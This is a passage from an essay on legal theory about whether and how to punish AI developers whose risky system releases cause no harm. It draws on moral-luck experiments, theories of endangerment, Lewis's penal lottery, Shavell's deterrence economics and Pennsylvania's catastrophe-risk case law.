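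The experiments on blame support the critics. Most people who see both endings hold the lucky and the unlucky person equally to blame, and they say the same when asked about the general principle. The intuition that the unlucky person is more to blame is poor support for a theory of desert, because people abandon it as soon as they notice that it depends on the outcome.

Defenders can reply that the questions were biased against their view. Kneer and Machery asked how wrong it was to *leave the child alone*, which both mothers did. Moore thinks the extra wrong lies in causing the death, and nobody asked about that. Showing people two nearly identical cases side by side may also pressure them to judge both the same way. Robinson and Darley worried about the opposite pressure, that participants would take any difference between two cases as a hint to assign different sentences, so they told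 participants they didn't have to.

The intuition about punishment is more stable, but it could still be mistaken, and people might have absorbed it from the law, as Katz and Moore feared. The case of Jenny's partner and the second piece of metal is another reason for caution, because the same habits of judgment that produce the discount also produce a result that nobody would defend.

The combination of equal blame and unequal punishment fits one defence of the discount, Yaffe's earlier distinction between censure and sanction. It is harder to reconcile with another defence, Abdul Aziz's view that actual harm is part of culpability.

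Robinson and Darley give a practical reason to take these intuitions seriously even if the intuitions are wrong about what offenders deserve. People may obey the criminal law less if it loses its moral authority with them. That is a good argument against abolishing the discount in murder cases, where 90% of the participants in the later study wanted one. It has little force for recklessness, where opinion is so divided that any rule will offend many people.

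### Juries and the disaster that did not happen

A court normally sees only one outcome of a defendant's conduct. Kneer and Machery note that legal judgment in ordinary life resembles the experiments in which each participant reads a single version of the story, and results affect judgments most in those experiments. A's jury would hear about thousands of deaths, and B's would hear about a product that had worked without incident.

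This could affect the verdict as well as the sentence. Jurors who know that no harm occurred may underestimate the risk and acquit B's leaders because it does not seem substantial, even if they believe that luck should make no difference. The size of this effect is uncertain. Kneer and Machery had no group that estimated the risk without knowing the ending, so the gap of twelve percentage points could arise because the tragedy made the danger look larger, the happy ending made it look smaller, or both. Even participants who read the happy ending put the chance of an accident at 47%, which is surely far too high for five minutes beside a bath.

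Learning about a risk from its result is sometimes rational. Suppose jurors initially think a system had either a 1% or a 20% chance of causing a disaster, with equal probability. Their average estimate is 10.5%. If a disaster happens, that estimate should rise to about 19%, because a disaster is twenty times as likely if the higher figure is correct. If nothing happens, it should fall only to about 9.5%. One harmless release is therefore very weak evidence that the system was safe, and jurors who treat it as strong evidence err in B's favour.

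Even if jurors are right to revise their estimate of the danger once they know the outcome, recklessness and negligence depend on the risk as it appeared when the company acted. A's leaders could not have learned from a disaster that had not yet happened. Judges could tell jurors to estimate the danger from the evidence available on the day of the release. They could also ask B's jurors whether they would have called the same decision reckless if thousands had died, and A's jurors whether they would have called it reckless if nobody had died. The side-by-side experiments suggest that this would bring the two juries closer on blame, though less so on punishment.

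## Whether an unrealized risk is a wrong, and how its size can be known

A court can identify an attempted murder by the offender's intent, without calculating a probability. Company B's leaders meant no harm, so their release differs from an ordinary product launch only in the chance that it would kill people. If the release has killed no one a year later, B's lawyers can ask whom the company wronged and how anyone could know how large the risk was.

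Antony Duff distinguishes attacking from endangering in *Criminalizing Endangerment*. He says that attempts are attacks that fail. A person endangers others when he does something he realizes might injure them, but doesn't intend harm. The danger can also be non-physical. Someone who tells you that a bank is sound, realizing that he may be wrong and that you may open an account there, endangers your interest in having accurate information. An attacker aims to injure his victim, so the victim has a complaint even if the attack fails. B's leaders did not aim to injure anyone, so any complaint against them has to rest on the risk itself.

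### Whether risk harms the people exposed to it

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) discusses a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, and she never does it again. Even if the housemate never finds out, nearly everyone would say that the shooter did something wrong. One explanation is that being at risk is itself a harm. If so, B harmed everyone its system might have killed, and the state could punish B even on the strict view that states may forbid only harmful conduct.

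Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that people want not to be in danger, and that a person's life goes worse when others frustrate that desire. Stephen Perry denies that this makes risk a harm, because people can prefer almost anything, including a risky life to a safe one, so a risk would harm some people and not others. Bowen does not think this refutes Finkelstein, since anyone who measures welfare by desires already accepts that it depends on what people happen to want. His own objection is that most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. A skier who hopes for snow gains nothing from it if he stays at home. By the same reasoning, the housemate loses nothing if she is endangered but not hurt. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire account but concedes that it is unpopular.

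John Oberdiek argues that the harm of being put at risk is lost autonomy. If someone lays a trap on a path, you lose the option of walking there safely, even if you never go that way. Bowen replies that a sleeping woman is not choosing between paths, and that a baby has no autonomy to lose, though playing Russian roulette on a baby is clearly wrong. The trap is also a poor model of B's release because it closes one path and leaves others open, whereas a system that could kill people anywhere leaves everyone with the same choices as before but makes all of them slightly more dangerous.

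Bowen also argues that no version of the idea that risk is itself a harm gives plausible amounts of harm. Two people face a 50% and a 25% risk of the same electric shock, and both receive it. If the shock does 100 units of harm and each risk does a proportionate amount, the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125, although both received the same shock. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk. But then the shock makes the first person worse off by only 50 units and the second by 75, which is just as odd.

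Bowen concludes that a risk can matter morally without being a harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, separates wronging from harming with the example of a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian. The pedestrian never notices her, but on several plausible accounts the driver has wronged him, whether or not she has also harmed him. Such a wrong is enough to justify some criminal offence if, as Feinberg holds, legislators may forbid whole kinds of conduct and not only the harmful instances.

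Imposing a risk may not justify a serious offence when the risk to each person is tiny. Spread evenly over eight billion people, a 1% chance of killing 5,000 is a risk to each of about one in 160 million, whereas the sleeping housemate faced about one in six. If B's wrong is only what it did to each person separately, it was so slight that hardly anyone could complain. The case for a heavy penalty then depends on adding the risks together. That case is easier to make for a disaster that could kill everyone, because a 1% chance of that is a 1% chance of death for each person.

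### Which probability counts

The 1% risk attributed to B's system depends on who is estimating it, not only on the system. Suppose someone has secretly removed the only round from a six-chambered revolver. The gun cannot fire, so the true chance is zero. A sensible person who saw the round go in but doesn't know it was removed would say one in six. A confused shooter who believes that five chambers are loaded would say five in six.

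The facts alone cannot determine the size of an unrealized risk. Alexander and Ferzan argue that someone who knew everything would know whether the harm was going to happen, so the probability would always be one or zero, and for an unrealized risk it would be zero. Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, agrees that probability cannot explain how someone creates a real danger that results in no harm, and he proposes a counterfactual test instead. As Stark (2019) describes the test in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, jurors ask how easily they can imagine circumstances in which the harm would have happened. This works well for a car that misses a child by a foot but badly for B, because jurors would have to imagine a chain of events that nobody has ever seen, and some would find that easy only because they had watched films about it.

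Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, explains real risks in terms of frequencies. If a thousand drivers pass a school at 50 miles per hour while the children are outside, they will hurt more children than a thousand drivers who pass at 30. He concludes that a risk is a result of the driver's conduct, even if it is not an injury, and that the law should treat it as a result. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing a risk in this statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm. The dispute hardly matters for B, because there are not a thousand similar releases to count.

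Alexander and Ferzan use the defendant's own estimate of the risk because they think any standpoint between the defendant's and that of someone who knows everything is arbitrary. They reject the "reasonable person" standard for the same reason. Simons points out the strange result that, on their theory, a man deserves punishment for strolling through a crowd purely in the sadistic hope that someone will bump into him and get hurt, however tiny the risk.

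Robinson thinks the Model Penal Code already goes too far in this direction. He imagines a law professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv after seeing television reports of what looks like a war zone. When they arrive, he learns that all the violence is in Ramallah and that his children were never in danger. Robinson reads the Code as making the professor guilty of reckless endangerment, because it judges the risk by "the circumstances known to him". He assumes most people would acquit the professor. He adds that most state legislators believe results matter, so when they copied the Code they adopted a definition that conflicts with their own views.

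Others measure the risk by the evidence. Oberdiek uses the highest probability of harm that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand from the evidence available to the defendant. Eric Johnson would calculate the probability from what the defendant knew, excluding what the defendant merely believed. Stark once accepted Johnson's view but now leans towards Oberdiek's, because courts cannot always tell which beliefs were false. This is particularly difficult with AI, because experts hold many beliefs that nobody can yet prove or disprove.

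Evidence seems the best measure of risk for B. By that measure, a risk can have been real even if nothing came of it, and its size does not depend on how anxious the leaders were. Alexander and Ferzan would object that "reasonable" is vague. Stark answers that vagueness is less troubling when it can only help the defendant. He would still require that the defendant believed in the danger, so he would convict nobody they would acquit.

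### The harmless powder and the harmless system

Criminal law has long had a similar problem with attempts that could not have succeeded. A man pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly believes is loaded, or stirs harmless powder into his wife's tea, thinking it is poison. Under the Model Penal Code and English law, courts judge such people on the facts as they believed them to be and convict them of an attempt. By the same reasoning, someone who tries to kill with a magic spell would also be guilty. Duff would acquit him, because anyone with ordinary intelligence and a basic knowledge of the world would realize that the method could not work.

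Suppose B's leaders believed that their system could kill millions, but it could not. If its test results looked alarming, their mistake resembles that of the man with the unloaded gun, since a sensible person could have made it. If it was a simple chatbot that they believed was a vengeful god, their mistake resembles that of someone relying on a magic spell.

Stark's reason for adapting Duff's test to recklessness in this way bears on the dispute about luck. In the English case of *Parker*, a lodger set fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house, hoping that the council would have to rehouse the tenant. The neighbours were away, and he argued unsuccessfully that he had never endangered their lives. Assuming he knew they might be at home, he was lucky that they were not. The people who feared their chatbot were not lucky that nobody died, because nobody was ever going to die. Those who object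 to rewarding luck therefore have no reason to insist on punishing them.

The comparison with attempts helps B's prosecutors less than it might seem. A poisoner wants his victim dead, and that intention is a reason to punish him even if the powder is harmless. If B's system was harmless, prosecutors could punish only the willingness of B's leaders to risk harm. The Model Penal Code's endangerment offence seems broad enough to cover that, since it includes conduct that only "may place" someone in danger. But a court applying Pennsylvania's version held in 1978 that merely appearing able to inflict harm is not enough. Robinson would call the harmless release attempted endangerment at most, one grade below creating a real risk.

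Leaders are more likely to misjudge the size of a real risk than to imagine one that doesn't exist. If they put the chance at 10% when the evidence supported only 1%, Alexander and Ferzan would hold them responsible for the 10%, while Stark would hold them responsible for the 1%, provided that a 1% risk was also too high to justify.

### A dangerous system thought safe

Suppose a third developer, C, had test results that pointed to a 5% chance of mass death. Its leaders never read the results, thought the system was safe and released it, and nobody was hurt. Under the Model Penal Code they have committed no endangerment offence, because they were at most negligent. Robinson finds this hard to reconcile with the Code's treatment of the law professor. The Code punishes a person who only imagines a danger, but not one who creates a danger through gross inattention.

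He suggests that legislators writing a code that takes results seriously would consider including a lesser crime of negligent endangerment. He allows that they might think such conduct too minor to punish, but a 5% chance of mass death is hard to call minor. *Is it Immoral to Punish the Heedless and Clueless?* (2009) replies to Alexander and Ferzan's argument against punishing negligence. Their argument is especially weak for C, whose leaders only had to read their own test results to learn of the risk.

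The table shows how each view would treat a release that hurt nobody, using Robinson's reading of the Code.

| The system | What its leaders believed | Model Penal Code | Robinson | Stark | Alexander and Ferzan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | That it was dangerous | Reckless endangerment | Reckless endangerment | Reckless | Culpable |
| Harmless, but looked dangerous | That it was dangerous | Reckless endangerment | Attempted endangerment at most | Reckless | Culpable |
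| Harmless, and looked it | That it was dangerous | Reckless endangerment | Attempted endangerment at most | Normally not reckless | Culpable |
| Dangerous, and looked it | That it was safe | No offence | Perhaps negligent endangerment | Not reckless, perhaps negligent | Not culpable |

### Proving a chance beyond reasonable doubt

A prosecutor can prove a risk beyond reasonable doubt even if a disaster was unlikely. Jurors can be sure that a revolver with one round in six chambers had a one-in-six chance of firing, because they know how revolvers work. With B's system, they would be unsure how large the chance of disaster was.

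Informed people's estimates of the chance that AI as a whole will cause a global catastrophe range from far below 1% to more than half. No one can estimate that chance from past frequencies, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened. Even a long run of harmless releases proves little. If every release carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, a hundred in a row would still pass without one about 37% of the time. The chance of a run without disaster would fall below 5% only after about 300 releases, and by then the systems would have changed too much for the early ones to be a guide.

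Disagreement among experts need not lead to an acquittal. Suppose two equally credible experts testify, and one puts the risk from B's release at 2% while the other puts it at one in a million. Jurors who have to decide which expert is right cannot rule out the lower figure and should acquit. But if they have to decide what a reasonable person would have estimated on the day of the release, the disagreement is part of the evidence, and someone who gave both experts equal weight would have estimated about 1%. Oberdiek's version of this test is even better for the prosecutor, because it uses the *gravest* reasonable estimate. B's lawyers would reply that a reasonable person could have accepted the lower figure and that B should have the benefit of the doubt, and they would probably win if the case rested on expert testimony alone.

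Alexander and Ferzan's measure seems to avoid this problem, since the prosecutor would only have to prove what B's leaders believed. But Walen thinks it would be impossible to sort out who really believed what about the risks they imposed. Stark adds that courts usually infer such beliefs from how obviously dangerous the conduct was. If the danger is in dispute, that inference is much weaker, and a prosecutor without a written estimate of the risk may need a confession.

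### Skipped tests and broken commitments

A driver who passes a school at 50 miles per hour in a 30 zone commits an offence whether or not a child is near, so the prosecutor has to prove the driver's speed rather than the probability of harm. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* bases such traffic offences on a principle of regulation, under which the state has reason to regulate conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm. The principle does not require each forbidden act to be dangerous. But it only gives legislators a reason to make the rule, and they need a further reason to make breaking it a crime.

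A statute that required safety tests before release would work the same way, and nobody would have to settle the disagreement about catastrophe. But the conviction would be for breaking the rule, and a developer with a harmless system could be guilty of the same offence. A penalty like the one for speeding would therefore be easier to justify than a long prison term. Legislators could justify heavier penalties for skipping the strictest tests if they required those tests only for systems with the most dangerous abilities.

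If no statute required the tests, skipping them would only be evidence. It could be good evidence of the leaders' state of mind, because leaders who cancelled tests their engineers had recommended probably knew there was something to find out. It is weaker evidence of how large the risk was, since the tests might have found nothing. Still, skipping a test gives up a chance to catch a fault, and a court may have data on how often such tests catch one. If such tests had found dangerous faults in three of the company's last twenty systems, a reasonable person would have worried about releasing the next one untested.

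B might answer that the whole industry skipped the same tests. Robinson's draft code would exempt a risk that people commonly take, but only if the community at large also thinks it lawful. An industry-wide practice of skipping tests would therefore not be exempt unless the public accepted it.

A broken commitment can be stronger evidence than a skipped test. Suppose B had published a promise not to release any system that could help someone make a biological weapon until it had passed certain tests, and then released one that hadn't passed them. The promise would show that B's leaders had considered this danger and thought an untested release unacceptable. But if courts relied heavily on such promises, a rival that had promised nothing would be harder to convict for skipping the same tests and releasing an equally dangerous system, and companies would soon learn to promise less.

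## Chance, deterrence and harms too large to punish afterwards

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis describes how a court could punish people for taking risks without estimating how large each risk was. He suggests that the state can expose offenders to a risk equal to the one they imposed on others, and that the outcome discount already works this way.

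### Punishing a risk with a risk

Lewis's two characters, Dee and Dum, each shoot at an enemy, but Dee hits and Dum misses. Like Feinberg, Lewis thinks that two such men deserve equal punishment, so he looks for a system that treats them equally even though one of them ends up far worse off. In this system, which he calls a penal lottery, every offender who has wrongfully put someone's life in danger draws a straw, and a short straw means death (or the maximum punishment that readers who reject the death penalty accept). The share of short straws matches the risk he imposed, so an offender who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Armies once punished mutinous regiments in a similar way, by giving each soldier a one-in-ten chance of execution.

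Lewis then changes the lottery one detail at a time. First, an official draws the straws before the trial instead of after it. Winners get a short prison sentence, so that the trial still matters when everyone already knows who has won. Next, the official replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the offender loses if the stand-in victim dies. In the last version the crime is its own re-enactment, so the offender gets the severe sentence if his real victim dies and the light one if the victim lives, which is the same as the outcome discount. Lewis sees no step at which the system becomes less just, so he concludes that the discount is just if the lottery with straws is. He is arguing that the law already punishes Dee and Dum equally. He is not calling for new sentences, as Bittner (2008) points out in *Punishment for Criminal Attempts*.

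On this view, the leaders of A and B also received equal punishment, because each faced a 1% chance of the severe sentence and a 99% chance of the light one. With the Model Penal Code's maximums of ten years and one year, the expected sentence for both is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.09 years. For someone who recklessly plays Russian roulette on another person, it is 2.5 years. The expected sentence rises with the danger, even though nobody has had to calculate that danger.

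This is an advantage when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. Lewis lists four things that "amount of risk" could mean, from an objective chance to whatever the offender happened to believe. If the outcome of the crime decides the lottery, the offender's risk matches the victim's in all four senses. The court would still have to find that B's leaders knowingly took an unjustified risk, but the exact size of that risk would not affect the sentence.

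The same numbers also show a weakness in Lewis's lottery, which matches the probability of the harm but not its size. B's release carried far more expected deaths than the game of roulette, yet B's leaders have less than half the expected sentence. The lottery works for Dee and Dum, who each had one victim, but a developer's leaders, with only one life each, cannot be punished in proportion to thousands of deaths.

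### Whether an equal chance is equal treatment

Lewis sets out the dispute about fairness as an exchange between "Yes" and "No". Yes says that all the offenders face the same odds under the same rules. No replies that some of them die and others go free. Yes blames fortune for that, and adds that courts do not try to equalize suffering, since they give a cheerful man the same term as a morose one. No objects that the state hands these people over to fortune. Yes answers that the state does this to soldiers and firefighters too, and that criminals enter the lottery voluntarily by committing their crimes. Lewis thinks Yes is winning the argument but that "truth and justice are still somehow on the side of 'No'". He suspects that the discount is unjust but admits he cannot explain why.

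Yes's best point is that people accept lotteries as a fair way to hand out burdens they cannot divide. An execution is such a burden, but a prison term can be divided. If legislators want A's and B's leaders to face 1.09 years each, they can sentence all of them to 1.09 years. Lewis also defends lotteries where dividing the burden has drawbacks, but dividing a prison sentence has none.

One class at Pomona College also doubted that equal lottery tickets amount to equal treatment, since an equal chance of winning a vote in a draw is not an equal right to vote. A student in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) objected that Lewis shows at most that a lottery is acceptable, and gives no reason to want one. Lewis mentions some practical benefits, including that a lottery is cheap and spares the court from measuring the risk. But Kadish, who also rejected the lottery, would not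 accept convenience as a reason to punish equally guilty people differently.

### When no court survives

The lottery also requires someone to survive to carry out the severe sentence. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to punish or be punished. Courts could try only developers whose risk-taking had not caused extinction, so a state that punished only results would never punish anyone for risking human extinction, however often developers did so.

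By Lewis's own reasoning, the leaders' deaths alongside everyone else would not count as punishment, even though their risk seems to match their victims' perfectly. He says, of the fear that defendants feel before a verdict, that a harm cannot count as punishment if it falls equally on the guilty and the innocent. The leaders' deaths would also add no deterrence, because they already knew they might die when they chose to release the system.

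After a harmless release that had carried a 1% risk of extinction, a court could still hold a lottery with real straws, in which B's leaders drew one of a hundred and were punished only if it was the short one. But the court would first have to establish that the risk was 1%, and avoiding that step was the lottery's main attraction. The leaders would also have a 99% chance of going free to take the same risk again, and ten such releases would carry almost a 10% chance of at least one disaster. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare leave open whether a lottery or equal prison terms would prevent more repeat offences. The answer is clearer for extinction, because a state that waits for the disaster never removes any reckless developers beforehand.

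Smaller disasters can have the same effect. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, observes that a catastrophe might disrupt society so badly that its legal system stopped working. Even if the courts survived, damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would be ten times worse. Weil therefore calls liability for actual harm an ineffective way to control uninsurable risks, those too large for any developer or insurer to pay for afterwards. He would add punitive damages after smaller accidents. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to focus on deterrence by "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil replies that this cannot work for extinction, a danger that the company's chief executive had publicly acknowledged.

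### What the developer stands to lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) analyses how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. Shavell also considers an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only $100 million, so it may build the plant anyway and may spend too little on safety.

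In a simplified model, a developer with assets *y* spends *x* on precautions against a disaster that would do harm *L*. The chance of disaster, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. The best *x* for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A developer who is liable for any harm but can pay no more than *y* will instead minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. If *y* is much smaller than *L*, the developer will spend too little.

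A developer with $100 billion in assets might have a new system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million, a hundredth as much. Tests that would halve the risk cost $500 million.

| | Society | Developer liable only if harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
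| Expected loss without tests | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected saving from tests that halve the risk | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the tests | $500 million | $500 million |

The tests are worth ten times what they cost, but the developer loses $450 million by running them. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect even the $100 billion.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe if the developer is liable only for negligence. A careful developer then owes nothing, so taking care removes all of its expected liability, not just part. If the tests cost $80 million, a developer liable regardless of fault would skip them, because they would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million. Under a negligence rule they would reduce it by $100 million, so the developer would run them. If the tests cost $500 million, it would skip them under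 either rule.

Insurance does not solve the problem unless the state requires it. A fair premium for covering the full $10 trillion would be $10 billion, and 99% of that would pay for losses beyond the developer's means. Shavell shows that people in this position may rationally decline to insure.

Fining the developer for the release itself would avoid the problem that it cannot pay for a harm larger than its assets. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an act with a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the state charges $100 for every such act, whether or not harm follows, people have the right incentive and need only $100 in assets instead of $1,000. Likewise, a developer with $100 billion cannot pay for a $10 trillion disaster but can pay $10 billion for a 0.1% chance of causing one.

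Shavell acknowledges the drawback that the authority must now know the probability of harm as well as its size. But the state does not need to get the figure exactly right if it fines only releases that skip required tests. If the developer is sure to be caught, any fine well above $500 million would make skipping the tests unprofitable. If the chance of being caught is only one in ten, the fine must exceed $5 billion, which the developer can still afford. A high fine would not discourage careful developers, as long as courts never punished them by mistake.

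Legislators could instead base the fine on what the developer gained. Shavell warns that a fine exactly equal to the gain can fail to deter if the court slightly underestimates the gain. If an offender gains $1,000 from an act that does $1 million of harm, and the court estimates the gain at $950, the offender still profits by $50. A fine at the Model Penal Code's limit of twice the gain leaves more room for error. If detection were certain, a court could underestimate the gain by almost half and the developer would still lose money on the release.

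### Why harmless cases carry most of the deterrence

The utilitarian argument that punishing attempts deters nobody does not apply to B. *Punishing Attempts* recounts H. L. A. Hart's discussion of this argument, which is that people who set out to commit a crime expect to succeed, so a penalty for failing will not influence them. B's leaders expected not to cause harm, so a penalty for mass death would have seemed remote to them, but they would have expected to incur a penalty for the release.

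*Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell, 1990) answers the puzzle for ordinary attempts. Punishing failures as well as successes makes a person who does something dangerous more likely to face a penalty. Shavell counts any potentially harmful activity as an attempt, so his analysis covers B, which the criminal law's definition excludes.

Punishing attempts and risks that cause no harm adds most to deterrence when harm is unlikely and the penalty for causing it cannot rise. Suppose a life sentence lasts forty years and the police catch everyone. A gunman with an even chance of killing faces an expected twenty years if the state punishes only killings. A one-year sentence for misses adds six months. The leaders of a developer that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster face an expected 0.04 years, or about two weeks, if the state punishes only disasters. A one-year sentence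 for harmless releases raises that to about 1.04 years, 26 times as much. To match that by punishing only disasters, the state would need a sentence of more than a thousand years.

Shavell also argues that punishing attempts costs little, because police already looking for people who do harm will also catch others who try and fail. This is less true of AI, because no police force routinely investigates AI catastrophes. A state that wanted to find untested releases would have to hire inspectors who could recognize them.

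### Consequentialist reasons for a discount

None of this requires B's penalty to equal A's. Shavell (1985) concludes in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that deterrence may justify punishing attempts, but that it does not imply courts should punish them less than completed crimes. Others have offered several practical reasons for a lower penalty for attempts.

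The oldest argument for punishing attempts less than completed crimes is that the lower penalty gives an offender a reason to stop. If an attempt already carries the full penalty, he may as well finish the crime. Shavell replies that the state can be lenient to people who stop by choice while fully punishing those whom somebody else stops. This distinction is especially useful for an AI release, which continues for months. A developer that incurs the full fine on the first day has less reason to withdraw a system that starts to behave dangerously. Legislators could reduce the fine for a prompt withdrawal or add to it for each day the system stays in use. Even critics of the outcome discount could accept this, because the lower penalty would depend on something the developer did.

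A similar argument holds that someone who has failed once will have nothing to lose by trying again. Both Lewis and Shavell answer that the state can punish two attempts more heavily than one. In Shavell's example, the first attempt carries five years whether or not it succeeds, and causing harm on a second attempt carries ten. This assumes that courts can tell when someone has tried again. They usually could if an AI company sold its systems to the public, but a company that used a dangerous system only internally might take the same risk again unnoticed. The state must also avoid using its heaviest penalty first, since a company that already faces dissolution would face no greater penalty for a second release.

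The discount also saves money, because prison is expensive. On one theory that Lewis considers, the state should punish only enough to make crime unprofitable, so a failed crime that brings no profit would need no penalty. But B's release did bring a profit. Shavell distinguishes a person who enjoys breaking a window, and so gains only if the rock hits it, from a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river whether or not the waste hurts anyone. B is like the factory, because it kept its revenue and its head start although nobody died. Fines also cost society much less than prison does, so the expense of punishment is a reason to fine B rather than leave it unpunished. A more serious problem is that courts may wrongly penalize useful releases. Requiring the state to prove a specific breach, such as a skipped test, would reduce that danger without making the penalty depend on luck.

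Failure can also be evidence that an act was less dangerous than it seemed. Shavell accepts this in principle but thinks the evidence is often too weak to justify a much lower penalty. The evidence from a single harmless AI release is especially weak.

### The incentive to hide near misses

A near miss is an incident that causes little or no harm but shows that a much larger harm was possible. Suppose an engineer discovers that a released system has been helping a user make a biological weapon, and cuts off access in time. Other developers and the government need to know. But if near misses bring the same penalties as disasters, the company has a strong reason to keep quiet, and a near miss is easy to hide, unlike a disaster.

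If the fine is $10 billion and the company has a 20% chance of being caught hiding the incident, reporting it costs $10 billion and hiding it costs an expected $2 billion. If the fine is halved because nobody was hurt, hiding still costs less, at an expected $1 billion against $5 billion for reporting. The discount helps only if the company has something to gain from honesty. If a reputation for candour is worth $1.5 billion to the company, a fine of $1 billion would be low enough to make reporting worthwhile, because reporting would cost only $800 million more in expected fines than hiding.

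A discount for reporting would solve the problem more directly. If companies that hide an incident still faced the $10 billion fine, a fine below $2 billion for those that report one would make reporting cheaper. The reduced fine should still exceed the $500 million saved by skipping the tests, or a company could skip them, report the near miss and keep a profit.

Companies can also limit what they have to report by not monitoring or testing their systems, because they will then discover few near misses and have no alarming test results to conceal. A penalty for failing to test and monitor, whatever the tests might have found, would remove much of that advantage.

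### Deterrence and what B deserves

The deterrence argument gives the state a reason to penalize B without settling what B deserves. It would apply even if Ripstein's theory were right and B had wronged nobody before a law required the tests. It would also justify fining developer C, whose leaders never read their alarming test results, because the next developer would then be more likely to read its own. Alexander and Ferzan think C's leaders deserve no punishment. Anyone who believes the state may never punish people more than they deserve would therefore need a further argument for imprisoning B's or C's leaders, though perhaps not for a civil fine on their companies.

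Deterrence also cannot settle how much more severely to punish A than B. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, raising the sentence for it from ten years to forty adds only about eleven days to the expected sentence. A developer undeterred by ten years would hardly notice the difference, so the case for punishing A's leaders more heavily must rest almost entirely on desert.

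## Existing crimes of creating danger without causing harm

Several legal systems already punish people for risking a disaster that never happened. Under the Model Penal Code's general offence of reckless endangerment, B's leaders face at most a year in prison, however many people they endangered. But some codes also make it a crime to risk widespread harm, and laws on waste, workplaces and vehicles add offences aimed at companies. These offences are closer precedents for B than attempted murder, because a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant to hurt people.

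### Causing and risking a catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code covers catastrophes caused by fire, explosion, flood, poison gas, radioactive material and other means of causing widespread harm. Recklessly causing a catastrophe is a third-degree felony with a maximum of five years in prison, while recklessly risking one is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year. The section therefore does not raise B's maximum.

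Pennsylvania copied the Model Penal Code's offence almost word for word but changed the grades. FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe* lists recklessly causing a catastrophe as a second-degree felony and recklessly risking one as a third-degree felony. The Pennsylvania Legislature's *Sentence of imprisonment for felony* sets the maximums at ten and seven years, respectively. The maximum for risking a catastrophe is therefore 30% lower than for causing one, compared with 80% lower under the Model Penal Code.

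Pennsylvania's seven-year maximum for risking a catastrophe is longer than the five years it ordinarily allows for involuntary manslaughter, which covers most reckless killings there. Someone who risks a catastrophe and hurts nobody can therefore get a longer sentence than someone who recklessly kills one person. Few other American laws let the size of a risk count for more than a death in this way.

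The Model Penal Code also requires a person whose act threatens a catastrophe to take reasonable measures to prevent it or limit the damage. Knowingly or recklessly failing to do so is a further misdemeanour. If this rule applied to AI, B's leaders would commit a second offence by ignoring warnings after the release.

### The waste under Pittston

The leading Pennsylvania case concerns Elmo Scatena, who ran a garage in Pittston with his sons Gerard and Louis. From August 1978 to July 1979 they took in hundreds of thousands of gallons of industrial waste and poured it down a borehole on the premises, charging $150 and later $200 a truckload. The waste, which included at least 66,000 gallons of waste cyanide, collected in an abandoned mine beneath the town and broke out into the Susquehanna River on 29 July 1979.

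Two days later an oil sheen covered the river from bank to bank for 35 miles. Patches extended another 25 to 30 miles downstream to Danville, which drew its drinking water from the river. State officials contained most of the discharge. They poured dye into the borehole, and it came out in the river less than a day later.

A jury convicted all three Scatenas of risking a catastrophe. An appeal court threw out the convictions for lack of evidence, but the state's supreme court restored them by four votes to three. Larsen (1985), in *Commonwealth v. Scatena*, wrote for the majority that it was "of no moment" that a catastrophe had been averted, and that the officials' quick work did not make the dumping any less criminal. He also rejected the argument that the prosecution needed expert testimony on exactly how toxic the waste was. If the driver of a bus full of schoolchildren speeds through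 a red light and hits nothing, he reasoned, a jury needs no expert to tell it that the driver risked a catastrophe.

Justice Flaherty, dissenting, agreed that no catastrophe had to occur, but he objected that the prosecutors had never proved that one was possible. They had no evidence that the waste had killed any fish. Dichlorobenzene, which can damage the liver and kidneys, had turned up in the tap water of a Danville restaurant, but nobody testified that there was enough of it to hurt anyone. The prosecutors had also argued that the mine might explode or release cyanide gas. But the gas at the mouth of the tunnel was at only about 30% of an explosive level, and a defence expert put the cyanide gas at 1.2 parts per million, below the workplace limit of 4.

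Flaherty compared the case to dropping a lit match in the lobby of a skyscraper. This is irresponsible even if the floor is bare marble with nothing flammable nearby, but it risks a catastrophe only if something nearby could catch fire and burn the building down.

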